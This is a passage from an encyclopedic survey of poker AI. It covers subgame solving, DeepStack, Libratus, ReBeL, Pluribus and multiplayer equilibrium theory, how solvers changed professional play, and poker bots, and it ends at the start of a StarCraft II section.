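| Safe subgame solving | 9.84 | 72.6 |

In a smaller two-round game, unsafe solving beat the safe method, so its main drawback is that it fails unpredictably. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) found the same unevenness in other games. Unsafe solving did well and Maxmargin badly in Goofspiel, a bidding card game, while the opposite happened in Liar's Dice, a game of bluffing about hidden dice.

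Subgame solving also removes the need to round an opponent's bet to a size the blueprint covers. When the opponent bets an uncovered amount, the program builds a new subgame that begins with that exact bet. The alternative payoff for each opposing hand is what it could have earned from the best action the blueprint does cover, so an odd bet size should gain the opponent nothing. The program solves again after each further uncovered bet, so the method is called nested subgame solving. Brown and Sandholm tested it in a two-round game in which one player had no prepared response to a bet of three quarters of the pot. That player was exploitable for 1,465 mbb per hand with rounding and 119 with nested safe solving.

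### DeepStack

DeepStack, developed mainly at the University of Alberta, solves a subgame at every decision and stores no strategy for the whole game. Between decisions it keeps two lists. The first gives the probability that DeepStack holds each possible hand, given how it has played. The second gives an upper bound on what the opponent can earn with each possible hand, and DeepStack uses these bounds as the alternative payoffs when it solves the next subgame.

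After its own action, DeepStack updates its hand probabilities by Bayes' rule and takes new ceilings from the solution it has just computed. When a shared card appears, it removes the hands that have become impossible and looks up the ceilings for that card in the same solution. When the opponent bets, it changes neither the probabilities nor the ceilings, because the ceiling for each hand already allows for whatever the opponent might do with it next. DeepStack therefore never has to round an unfamiliar bet. Moravčík and colleagues call this procedure continual re-solving.

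Early in a hand, solving to the end would take too long, so DeepStack stops at the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of every hand either player might hold. Because these values depend on how both sides have played, the network takes both players' hand probabilities as input, along with the pot size and the shared cards. CFR changes those probabilities on every iteration, so the program has to run the network again each time.

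To train the network, the researchers solved 10 million random situations that begin after the fourth shared card, using more than 175 core-years of computing. They then used this network to help solve a million situations from the round before, and trained a second network on the results. Looking ahead only four actions shrinks the problem from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. Considering only a few bet sizes shrinks it further, to about 10^7, which one consumer graphics card could solve in under five seconds.

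Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's errors stay below ε and the program runs T iterations of CFR, its exploitability stays below

k1 × ε + k2 / √T,

where k1 and k2 are constants that depend on the game. The proof does not cover the version that played, because that version ignored most bet sizes. Local best response, however, lost at least 350 mbb per hand to DeepStack in every setting they tried. An exploiter that looks further ahead might still find a weakness.

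### Libratus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University. It plays from a detailed blueprint early in the hand and solves subgames later. The blueprint treats every hand separately in the first two betting rounds, then groups 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million buckets in the third round and 2.4 billion into 1.25 million in the fourth. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that Libratus uses the coarse later part only to estimate alternative payoffs. From the third round on, or sooner if little of the game remains, it solves the rest of the hand with no card grouping and solves again after each unexpected bet. It also varies its own bet sizes from hand to hand, so opponents have to keep adapting.

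In the first two rounds, Libratus usually still rounded an opponent's bet to the nearest size in the blueprint. To reduce the rounding error, it recorded which first-round bet sizes its opponents used most and how far each was from a size in the blueprint. Overnight it computed responses to some of them and added the finished ones to the blueprint. The new responses were approximate equilibrium play and worked against any opponent, so this was mostly not an attempt to exploit the players' habits.

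Most of Libratus's strength came from subgame solving. Its blueprint strategy alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, by 8 ± 15 mbb per hand, while the full Libratus beat it by 63 ± 28. DeepStack needed a large computing cluster only for its preparation. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *CMU Group Describes "Superhuman" Poker AI in Science* (2017), Libratus used the center's Bridges supercomputer both to prepare its strategy and to play.

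### The matches of 2016 and 2017

| | DeepStack | Libratus |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 7 to December 12, 2016 | January 11 to 30, 2017 |
| Opponents | 33 professionals from 17 countries | Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou |
| Hands | 44,852 | 120,000 |
| Margin, mbb per hand | 492, or 486 after adjusting for luck | 147 |
| Significance | Over 4 standard deviations from zero, or over 20 after adjusting for luck | p = 0.0002 |
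| Prizes | 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the top three finishers | 200,000 US dollars, shared among all four |

DeepStack's researchers recruited self-described professionals through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 hands, which 11 players did. DeepStack beat 10 of them by a statistically significant margin. The most successful of the 11 lost 70 mbb per hand, which could have been chance, while others lost more than 1,000. Because the losses varied so widely, DeepStack's larger average margin does not show that it was stronger than Libratus.

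Brown and Sandholm objected that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in two-player no-limit poker, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs. Libratus's four opponents were top specialists, and it beat each of them individually. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it won more than $1.8 million in chips from them in total. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the remaining $120,000 depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four. This gave them more reason to keep playing carefully than most of DeepStack's opponents had. The p-value was calculated as if all hands were independent, which is only approximately true because the program changed overnight and the players studied it. Even so, Libratus has the better claim to have beaten the best humans, although DeepStack's match ended first.

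### ReBeL and public belief states

DeepStack learned its values from random situations, which Brown and colleagues compare to learning Go from boards with stones placed at random. Their program ReBeL, built at Facebook AI Research in 2020, learned its values through self-play, as AlphaZero does. To make this work, they had to describe a poker position in a way that gives it a single value.

In one thought experiment, each player receives one of 52 cards, but only a referee sees them. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card. The referee looks at the actual card and draws an action with those probabilities. Everyone then updates their beliefs about both cards by Bayes' rule. This game is strategically the same as the ordinary one if the players know each other's strategies, but no player has private information. A position consists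 of the public actions plus 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. Researchers call this a public belief state.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates the idea with Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. Suppose the first player follows the equilibrium in which she opens by betting every king and a third of her jacks. If she passes, she holds a jack with probability 0.4 and a queen with probability 0.6, and the second player holds a jack, queen or king with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The word "pass" and these two distributions make up the public belief state. A network given only the word "pass" could not determine the state's value, since a first player with a different strategy would pass with different cards.

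In a two-player zero-sum game, each public belief state has a unique value, so a program can learn these values as AlphaZero learns the values of chess positions. ReBeL solves a short subgame with CFR, stores the values as training data for its network, moves to a state at the edge of the subgame, and repeats. In a reduced form of hold'em, a program using a network trained this way played accurately, while a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful.

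ReBeL also handles safety differently. During a match it does not know the opponent's real strategy, so its search may start from wrong beliefs. It stops CFR at a randomly chosen iteration and assumes that both players follow the strategies from that iteration, instead of offering alternative payoffs. A single search may produce an easily exploited strategy. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes, for example, a search may recommend always playing rock, which is harmless if this happens in 40% of searches and opponents cannot predict when. Brown and colleagues proved that play approaches equilibrium when averaged over these random choices. By their account, earlier programs all relied on unsafe search at least in part, because the safety constraints hurt performance. DeepStack, for instance, sometimes relied on its estimate of the opponent's hands to solve faster.

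ReBeL beat Dong Kim by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. Kim had done best of the four professionals who played Libratus, losing 29 mbb per hand. ReBeL never took more than five seconds over a decision and could adapt to any number of chips. The researchers published its code only for Liar's Dice, partly because releasing the poker version would make cheating easier.

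### Student of Games

Student of Games, a program by Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), applies one algorithm to games with and without hidden information. ReBeL searches to a fixed depth, while Student of Games grows its search tree by alternating between running CFR on the current tree and adding positions that seem relevant. A network supplies the values at the edges of the tree. The program retains DeepStack's continual re-solving and, like ReBeL, trains on situations that arise in self-play.

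In no-limit hold'em, it beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available program, by 7 mbb per hand over 3.1 million hands. It also beat the leading program for Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a fugitive whose position they rarely see. In chess, it was stronger than the Stockfish 8 engine running on four threads with one second per move. But it won only 2 of 400 Go games against AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search when nothing is hidden. If so, the program was weaker at Go because it used a method general enough to handle hidden information too.

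### The cost of hidden hands

All these programs have to track every hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, and two players can hold about 1.6 million pairs of hands. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) explain that poker solvers do not need to go through the pairs, because a shortcut like the one Johanson and colleagues used to compute best responses makes the work grow with the number of hands instead.

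Other games have far more hidden possibilities. The input to ReBeL's networks grows in proportion to their number, and Student of Games has to list them all. In fog-of-war chess, where players see only part of the board, there can be up to 10^18 positions to consider, too many to list during a game.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) keeps the opponent's option to take an alternative payoff, but samples hidden states from a learned model instead of listing them all. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) trains a network to play two-player no-limit hold'em without card abstraction, subgame solving or any other search. The network can bet any amount, and after four days of training it beat local best response by a wide margin.

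## Pluribus: beating professionals at six-player poker

DeepStack and Libratus relied on the minimax theorem, which guarantees that an equilibrium player won't lose on average, but only in games with two sides. Most people play poker at larger tables, and six-player no-limit hold'em is the most popular format. In 2019 Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at this format, although no theorem guaranteed that its method would work. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes the program.

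### What goes wrong with more than two players

With three or more players, even finding an equilibrium is hard. In 2019 nobody knew an efficient algorithm for finding one in two-player games whose payoffs do not add up to zero. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any of those two-player games can be turned into one by adding a player who makes no decisions and whose payoff offsets the other two players' total. The best exact methods could handle only games with a handful of strategies per player.

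With more than two players, CFR still runs and drives each player's average regret toward zero. But the two-player proof replaces the opponent's record of play with a single average strategy, and with two opponents, their separate averages can produce combinations of play that never occurred in training. For example, if both opponents bluff in every odd round of training and neither bluffs in the even rounds, each bluffs half the time on average. If they follow those averages independently, exactly one of them will bluff in half of all hands, which never happened in training. MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that strategies learned together can therefore stop being an equilibrium once the players use them separately.

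A game with several players can also have equilibria that pay the same player different amounts. Three-player Kuhn poker, which adds a third player and an ace to the two-player game, has an infinite family of equilibria, according to *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026). Two-player Kuhn poker also has infinitely many, but they all have the same value. In *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017), at one pot size, the third player's total bluffing frequency with a jack or a queen can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/5. She earns the same throughout that range, but her choice moves money from one opponent to the other, so an opponent can play perfectly and still earn less.

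### The Lemonade Stand Game

Alice, Bob and Candy sell lemonade on the beach of a round island with twelve possible spots, numbered like a clock. Every night, each picks a spot for the next day without knowing the others' choices. Customers walk to the nearest stand, so each stand earns, in dollars, the sum of its distances to the next stand on either side. If two stands share a spot, they earn $6 each and the third earns $12. The three incomes always add up to $24.

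With stands at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, each person earns $8 and nobody can gain by moving, so this is an equilibrium. So are 1, 5 and 9 o'clock, and 2, 6 and 10. Suppose each person works out an equilibrium alone. Alice picks the first and sets up at 12, Bob picks the second and sets up at 1, and Candy picks the third and sets up at 2. Bob earns $2 and the others earn $11 each. Bob could have earned $10 in the wide gap on the other side of the island, so the combination is not an equilibrium, although each person followed one. In a two-player zero-sum game, strategies taken from different equilibria always form an equilibrium together.

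Two players can also gang up on the third. If Alice and Bob set up opposite each other, Candy earns $6 wherever she goes, and they share the other $18. If Candy stays at 2 o'clock and they move to 1 and 3, she earns only $2. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes two tournaments in which programs from nine teams played this game for 100 days at a time and could not send messages. Random play would put two stands opposite each other on 22.9% of days. The programs did so on 67.6% of days in the first tournament and 96.7% in the second. Players rarely earned less than $6, and in the second tournament this happened to a player on only 1.6% of days.

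Two players can hurt another without planning to. In a small game by MacQueen and Wright, the first player either relaxes or defends, and the other two each attack either her or one another. If she relaxes while they attack each other, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, because an opponent who switched to attacking her would lose to the other opponent exactly as much as they won from her. But if both happen to attack her, they both profit at her expense. Defending would have protected her without losing her anything. Since relaxing is also an equilibrium strategy, the equilibrium concept gives her no reason to prefer defending.

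Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on equilibrium as the goal and aimed for a program that consistently beat top professionals. Earlier results were somewhat encouraging. *Empirical Analysis of Fictitious Play for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Games* (2020) mentions an exact equilibrium strategy for three-player Kuhn poker that beat various class-project programs, though these opponents may have been too weak to expose its faults.

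### How Pluribus was trained

Each player starts every hand with 100 big blinds. Pluribus begins from a blueprint strategy for the whole game, learned through self-play with a Monte Carlo version of CFR and no human data. Early in training it tried limping, which means calling the big blind instead of raising or folding. It gradually stopped limping except in the seat that has already paid half a big blind, which matches professionals' advice.

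The abstraction was coarse. After the first betting round, the blueprint sorted the hands in each round into only 200 buckets, while Libratus used 2.5 million for the third round alone. In 95% of iterations after the first 200 minutes, training skipped most actions with very negative regret. This saved time and made the buckets effectively finer. In the second round, a bucket covers 6,434 situations on average, but good players fold most hands early in six-player poker, so many of these situations hardly ever arise. Skipping them lets each bucket's strategy fit the more common ones.

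Pluribus trained for eight days on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core-hours and less than 512 gigabytes of memory. This would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors with 128 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processors. Libratus had used 100 processors, and AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics processors in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

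### Search with several possible futures

Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first betting round and searches for a better strategy in every later one. Subgames grow exponentially with the number of players, so Pluribus could not always solve to the end of the hand as Libratus did. Brown and Sandholm also thought preparing value networks like DeepStack's might not be feasible with six players.

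Pluribus therefore stops searching early when more than two players reach the second round, and it uses a method that takes less computation to value the positions where it stops. It prepares four versions of the blueprint for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint itself. Each of the other three multiplies the probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. For example, if the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 60% and raises 20%, the version that favors folding folds about 56% of the time, calls 33% and raises 11%. Each player still in the hand chooses one of the four versions, or a mixture, and the search treats this choice as one more move in the game.

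Without this choice, the search could settle on always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, like any program that looks one move ahead. Once the opponent can switch to always playing paper, rock loses and the search goes back to mixing rock, paper and scissors. An earlier two-player program by the same researchers let only the opponent choose, which made the program too defensive, so in Pluribus every player chooses. Stopping the search early probably cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

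Pluribus also balances its play across all the hands it could hold. For every player, including itself, it tracks the probability an outside observer would assign to each of the 1,326 possible hands. It then computes a strategy for each hand it might have before choosing an action for the hand it actually has.

Pluribus uses unsafe subgame solving, which assumes that opponents have so far played as Pluribus would have. This makes the search about four times faster, because players would already have folded most hands and Pluribus can ignore them. To limit the harm if the assumption is wrong, Pluribus always solves again from the start of the current betting round, which allows for opponents who changed their strategy during that round. It keeps fixed only the actions it has already taken with its own hand.

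### The experiments

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker.

| | Five professionals, one Pluribus | One professional, five copies of Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 13 professionals, five at a time | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, separately |
| Hands | 10,000 over 12 days | 5,000 each |
| Pluribus's margin, mbb per hand | 48 | 32 |
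| Standard error, mbb per hand | 25 | 15 |
| One-tailed p-value | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| Payment | $50,000, divided according to results | $2,000 each, plus $2,000 for the better result |

The researchers knew the exact probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions, so they could estimate much of the effect of lucky cards and choices and remove it from the reported margins without biasing the result. This cut the variance by a factor of about nine. Without this adjustment, the standard error in the first experiment would have been around 75 mbb, too large for a margin of 48 mbb to mean much.

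Even so, the first result is only just significant. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checked only whether Pluribus was winning. A two-tailed test would have doubled the p-value to about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The analysis leaves out 13 hands that the professionals played beyond the planned 10,000. Including them would have raised the margin from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb per hand, so a few hands could still noticeably change the average.

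The experiment with five copies of Pluribus is statistically stronger, but it involved only two people. Elias, who according to Carnegie Mellon University held the record for World Poker Tour titles, lost 40 mbb per hand with a standard error of 22. Ferguson lost 25 with a standard error of 20, so his loss could have been chance. The copies could not deliberately collude, because Pluribus does not know who its opponents are and does not adapt to them.

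This format tests a property of equilibria that holds with any number of players. If all six seats follow the same equilibrium strategy, a single player who deviates can at best break even over all the seats, and neither Elias nor Ferguson did better than that. Against five humans, the program has no such guarantee from game theory, and the evidence is weaker.

The professionals had little time to look for weaknesses. None played more than 9,121 hands in the first experiment, compared with 30,000 for each of Libratus's opponents, although they knew which player was Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm note that people learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs after those programs had defeated top players.

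The results for individual professionals are much noisier than the overall margin, with standard errors from 86 to 515 mbb per hand. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on a poker-playing language model, remarks that one top professional finished roughly even. These errors are too large to tell whether that player really matched the field.

### Why it worked without a guarantee

Six-player poker may be closer to a two-player game than it appears, since early folding leaves only two players in many hands. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Noam Brown and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the program CICERO, suggests that self-play may have been enough for Pluribus because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

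Diplomacy provides some evidence for this view. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player variant but did poorly in the seven-player game against six programs trained on human games. Both versions use the same map and rules, so the difficulty came from having several opponents who could also be allies.

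MacQueen and Wright looked for the properties of a game that would make self-play safe. If each player's payoff is the sum of her payoffs in separate two-player games, one against each opponent, and the payoffs in each of those games always add up to the same number, then the average strategies from low-regret self-play form an equilibrium. The game of relaxing and defending also meets this condition, so a second is necessary, that the equilibrium strategies be close to an equilibrium within each two-player game taken by itself. In that example they are not, because each attacker could profit from the relaxed player if the other attacker were absent.

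For a game that only roughly splits up in this way, let δ be the largest error in the payoffs. Let γ be the most that any player could gain by deviating in one of the two-player games. With n players, a strategy learned in self-play then does worse than it did in training by at most

(n − 1) × γ + 2 × δ,

whatever the opponents do, as long as they don't coordinate their random choices.

Multiplayer poker does not split exactly into two-player games. In a toy game called Bad Card, a player who calls with a losing card loses the same amount whether one or two opponents call with winning cards, so her total loss is not the sum of separate losses to each opponent. This problem disappears if players never fold a winning card. MacQueen and Wright conjecture that Texas hold'em is similar, and that good players may stay within a part of the game that nearly splits into two-player games.

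They could test the idea only on three-player Leduc hold'em, using strategies that CFR+ had learned from different random starting points. On average γ was 0.004 and δ was 0.009, giving a bound of about 0.026. When strategies from different runs played each other, the actual losses were two to three times smaller than the bounds. In a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, γ and δ were much higher, as the theory predicts. CFR+ also came within 0.013 of an equilibrium in every Leduc run, whereas an earlier study of ordinary CFR had reported 0.130 and led researchers to think the algorithm failed in that game.

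Texas hold'em itself is too large to check in this way. The Leduc figures also cover only opponents who learned by self-play, so they give no upper limit on how much Pluribus could lose to people who play in ways that self-play never explores, or to two players who secretly work together.

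## How solvers changed professional poker

Professionals learned equilibrium play from solvers, commercial programs that approximate an equilibrium for one poker situation at a time. Players call the resulting strategy GTO, for "game theory optimal". Libratus and Pluribus remained research systems.

Commercial solvers existed before either match. PioSOLVER, one of the best known, had reached version 1.6 by October 2015, according to its *UPI (Universal Poker Interface) documentation* (2015), although Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* places the flurry of commercial solvers after Pluribus's win in 2019. Frontier Economics' *Nashing in* describes players who worked out equilibria of simplified poker with little more than pen and paper, then moved on to solvers that cost a few hundred pounds.

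Later services added libraries of solutions computed in advance. GTO Wizard, which sells subscriptions to such a library, also solves situations that its users set up. In September 2026 it extended this to the first betting round of tournament hands, where the calculation has to convert chips into expected prize money. *More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026) relays the company's claim that such a problem used to take about 30 minutes and now usually takes a second, with up to nine players at the table. At most three of them can go on to see the shared cards. The regular price was $359 a month, or $289 a month on an annual plan.

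### Studying with a solver

The user gives the solver each player's chips, the shared cards, the bet sizes each player may use, and each player's range (the hands that player might hold). The solver returns the probability of taking each action with each hand.

According to PokerNews' *What Is GTO Poker?* (2026), which summarizes a video by GTO Wizard, a solver fixes one player's strategy, finds the other's most profitable reply, then switches sides, repeating this thousands of times. Followed literally, this procedure could cycle through the same strategies without settling, so algorithms such as CFR shift probabilities gradually.

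GTO Wizard says it solves the last betting round of pot-limit Omaha, where each player holds at least four private cards, to within 0.1% of the pot. That is 10 mbb in a pot of 10 big blinds. The figure applies to the simplified game the user set up, so it doesn't cover an opponent who bets a size the user left out or holds hands the user thought impossible.

A hand from Show of Force's *High Stakes Poker Hand Review* shows how players use solver output. In an online game with blinds of $50 and $100, the author had re-raised before the flop (the first three shared cards). PioSOLVER's solution was then to bet a quarter of the pot 55% of the time. The author had entered a simplified range of hands, believing that getting the overall frequency of re-raises right matters more than getting the exact hands right, and that the simplification loses little.

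Players then drill the solution in a trainer, a program that deals them similar situations and records how they do. GTO Wizard distinguishes two types of error. In a mixing mistake, the player chooses an action that is part of the solution, but too often or too rarely. In a pure mistake, the player chooses an action that the solution never uses.

In Kuhn poker, some mistakes lose chips only if the opponent adjusts to them. A first player who always folds a queen to a bet, instead of sometimes calling, loses nothing by it until the opponent notices and starts bluffing with every jack. Calling a bet with a jack, however, loses an extra chip every time.

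Locking (also called node locking) uses a solver to exploit an opponent's mistakes rather than to find a strategy that can't be exploited. The user fixes a known mistake at one decision and solves the rest of the game around it. For example, if the user sets the second player's bluffs in Kuhn poker to zero, then in the solution the first player folds every queen to a bet. Pitt (2026), in *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver*, gives the company's own example from two-player Omaha. If the opponent re-raises too rarely before the flop, the solution is for the other player to enter the pot with many more hands. GTO Wizard also offers eight ready-made opponents, including a "maniac" and a "calling station", with fixed bad habits at every decision.

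### Overbets

An overbet is a bet larger than the pot. Before Libratus, many strong players avoided large overbets, which they associated with bad players who went all in for no reason.

The case for overbetting comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose a player bets b into a pot of p on the last round, and his hand is either certain to win or a bluff. A caller risks b to win p + b, so calling breaks even when the share of bluffs is

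b / (p + 2b).

A third of a player's bets can be bluffs when he bets the size of the pot, and 10/21, or almost half, when he bets ten times the pot. The bigger bet wins more with the best hands and lets him bluff more often, provided he has enough of those hands to balance the bluffs.

The choice of bluffs also matters more with huge bets, because a caller needs one of a few very strong hands. The best bluffs contain a card that makes those hands less likely. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) recounts how Claudico, a program that lost to professionals that year, overbet without properly accounting for this. Its developers removed the largest bets from its late-hand solver partway through the match. Dong Kim, one of its opponents, told them afterward that the professionals had analyzed those bets and found that they had been making money.

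Libratus used overbets far more successfully two years later. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Noam Brown recalled that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, while Libratus would sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. A professional holding the second-best possible hand might take five minutes to decide. According to Brown, the players left the match saying they would overbet more, and the tactic became much more popular in high-stakes games.

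Brown built the program and was speaking six years later, so his account is anecdotal evidence from an interested party. *My Reflections* gives his account some support, because it described overbets as "likely underutilized by even the best human players" before Libratus existed. But professionals could also have found overbets in commercial solvers, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the match.

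### Donk bets

A donk bet opens a betting round against the player who raised in the previous one. The name comes from "donkey", slang for a poor player, and most professionals avoided the play. Carnegie Mellon University reported in 2019 that Pluribus made donk bets far more often than the professionals it defeated, and Brown thought some of its tactics might change how professionals play. Scientific American lists the donk bet among plays that computers have rehabilitated.

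The professional Ping Liu gave a different account in an early 2021 Card Player interview, *Shifts In Poker Strategy With Ping Liu*, crediting solvers with making donk bets much rarer over the previous decade. A donk bet is a bet by a player who only called in the previous round, made before the raiser has acted. The player who raised before the flop usually has more of the strongest hands, so the caller generally does best to check (decline to bet) and let the raiser act. If the caller bets only good hands, opponents can also infer that every check is weak. Low shared cards such as 4-5-6 are an exception, because the caller is more likely than the raiser to hold a straight or two pairs.

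Both accounts can be true. Liu was describing the many players who used to make donk bets in the wrong places, while Pluribus faced elite professionals who may have avoided the bet even where it was right. If so, solver study taught weaker players to make fewer donk bets and the best players to make a few more. This interpretation rests on one professional's recollection and one program's play.

### Changes that solvers did not cause

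Some changes that people associate with solvers started earlier. Liu recalled that the standard raise before the flop shrank from about three big blinds to two by around 2014, before PioSOLVER's 2015 documentation.

Kreiß (2016), in *The Pre-Flop Game in Online Poker*, compared about 15 million online hands from 2009 with about 15 million from 2015, at tables with a big blind of $1 or $2. On their first decision, players raised 18.8% of the time in 2015, up from 15.7% in 2009, and folded 64.9%, down from 69.3%. Solvers were too new in 2015 to explain much of that shift. Kreiß suggested that online poker schools contributed. One of them grew from 1.8 million members in 2008 to over 7 million in 2015. The United States had also restricted online poker in 2011, so the two samples contain different groups of players.

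A similar comparison for the years since 2015 would be better evidence of solvers' influence than professionals' recollections, which are most of the evidence for now. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) proposed a standard file format that could support an open database of poker hands, like the game databases chess players use.

### How much people learn

Solver output is difficult to learn from. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) calls solvers "silent oracles" because they give an exact frequency, such as betting 33.4% of the time, without a reason that a player could apply to another hand. Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, made the same complaint about equilibrium strategies stored in huge files. They used machine learning to extract one rule simple enough for people to apply, and it performed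 significantly better than the best earlier rule.

Professionals memorize the solutions for simple, common situations and look for general lessons in rarer ones, according to Scientific American. They still have trouble mixing their actions. Darren Elias, who lost to five copies of Pluribus, told Carnegie Mellon that people try to mix as the program does, but that most cannot do it in a perfectly random and consistent way, Smithsonian Magazine reported.

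Players also learn equilibrium habits without solvers. In *Blind Stealing* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2013), experienced online players and novices played a simplified form of hold'em in a laboratory, and the experienced players bet and called at rates closer to equilibrium from the start. A fair test of solver study would therefore have to separate its effect from that of ordinary practice, for example by giving solvers to only some of a group of equally experienced players.

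The sellers' published numbers measure how well their programs play, not how much their customers improve. In a 2026 benchmark, GTO Wizard reported that its program beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb per hand, and that the language model GPT-4 lost 1,362 ± 256 mbb per hand to it. Folding every hand would have lost only 750.

### Uniform play or room to exploit

Liv Boeree, a former professional and World Series of Poker champion, told Scientific American that poker went from a "fuzzy art to a hard science". She said that most players who refused to use solvers fell behind, and that anyone who tried to play against the best at high stakes without one would get "eaten alive". She also felt that solvers took some of the magic out of the game.

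Players who study the same solutions should come to play more alike, but Phil Galfond, a leading high-stakes professional, rarely tries to play the equilibrium strategy. In *Don't Play Like a Solver but Think Like a Solver*, Galfond writes that many of his peers regard GTO expertise as the key to success. He disagrees but still urges players to study solvers. Igor Kurganov, a former professional, told *Scientific American* that adjusting to an opponent's mistake earns more but makes the player exploitable in turn, so he adjusts less against opponents who seem as good as he is.

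Computer experiments show that adjusting to opponents is profitable. In tests against flawed opponents, *AlphaExploitem* earned about twice as much per hand when it had access to the earlier hands of the match as the same trained program earned without them, and it stayed close to equilibrium.

*SRP as PFR vs 1*, an unsigned set of statistics, also offers a little evidence from human play by comparing online players with solver solutions. When they had raised before the flop and had to act first on it, both the strongest winners and ordinary regulars bet much more often than the solutions do. The notes suggest that this can be profitable if opponents fold too often or raise too rarely. But the strongest group contained only three players, according to the companion page *Results 2023*, and the statistics cannot show whether they departed from the solutions on purpose.

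Solver study has probably made play more uniform in the early, common situations that people can memorize. Later in a hand, there are too many situations to memorize and everyone makes mistakes, so a player who can spot an opponent's errors still has an advantage. Knowing the equilibrium gives the player a standard for recognizing them.

### Bots and real-time assistance

A program that teaches good play can also play in someone's place. Libratus itself didn't look like a serious danger of this kind in 2017, since it used more than 7,000 times the processing power of a high-end laptop, according to Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker*. But strong commercial bots already existed. Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots* (2024) describes a group of Russian students whose bot, "the brain", beat programs from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta in computer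 poker contests in 2012 and 2013.

The students first ran the bot themselves, then let partners run it for a share of the winnings. Players complained about losing to robotic opponents, and poker sites began using detection software. The bot's makers found ways around each new defense and eventually sold the bot to anyone who wanted it. SEON's *Worried a poker bot farm is hiding on your iGaming site?* describes a 2020 data leak that exposed another large operation, with 60,000 sessions on 50 sites and $3 million in winnings. SEON sells fraud-detection software, so it benefits commercially if the threat looks large.

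Bloomberg reporter Kit Chellel found that some online poker clubs invited the bots in because customers leave when they see empty tables. The students' company, by then called Deeplay, started selling poker sites bots to fill their tables.

Real-time assistance is harder to detect because a real person still clicks the buttons, but consults a solver or a library of solutions before acting. The same software is also a legitimate study tool once the game is over. Major poker sites forbid its use during play, and large live tournaments such as the World Series of Poker restrict electronic aids at the table. Faster services make the rule harder to enforce. A solution that took half an hour was useless during a hand, but GTO Wizard says its tournament solver now answers in seconds and works on a phone.

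Some companies are trying to change who plays whom. Deeplay's founders told Chellel that they want to match people with opponents of similar skill, to protect newcomers and people who play for fun. Chaffin (2026) reported in *Chess.com Launches Poker Training Program* that Chess.com had opened a poker training site called Gambit in 2026, which rates players as the company's chess site does and involves no real money. This gives players much less reason to cheat.

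## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games with large professional scenes. Their players all act at once in real time, whereas poker players take turns and choose among a few actions. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league of human StarCraft II players, and OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions at a restricted version of the game.

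StarCraft II is a war game, usually for two players, who each command one of three races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. Players send workers to gather resources, spend the resources on buildings and armies, and lose when they have no buildings left. They see enemy units only near their own, so they have to scout. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions. Each action combines a command, any group of the player's units and a target, which allows about 10^26 choices at every step (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

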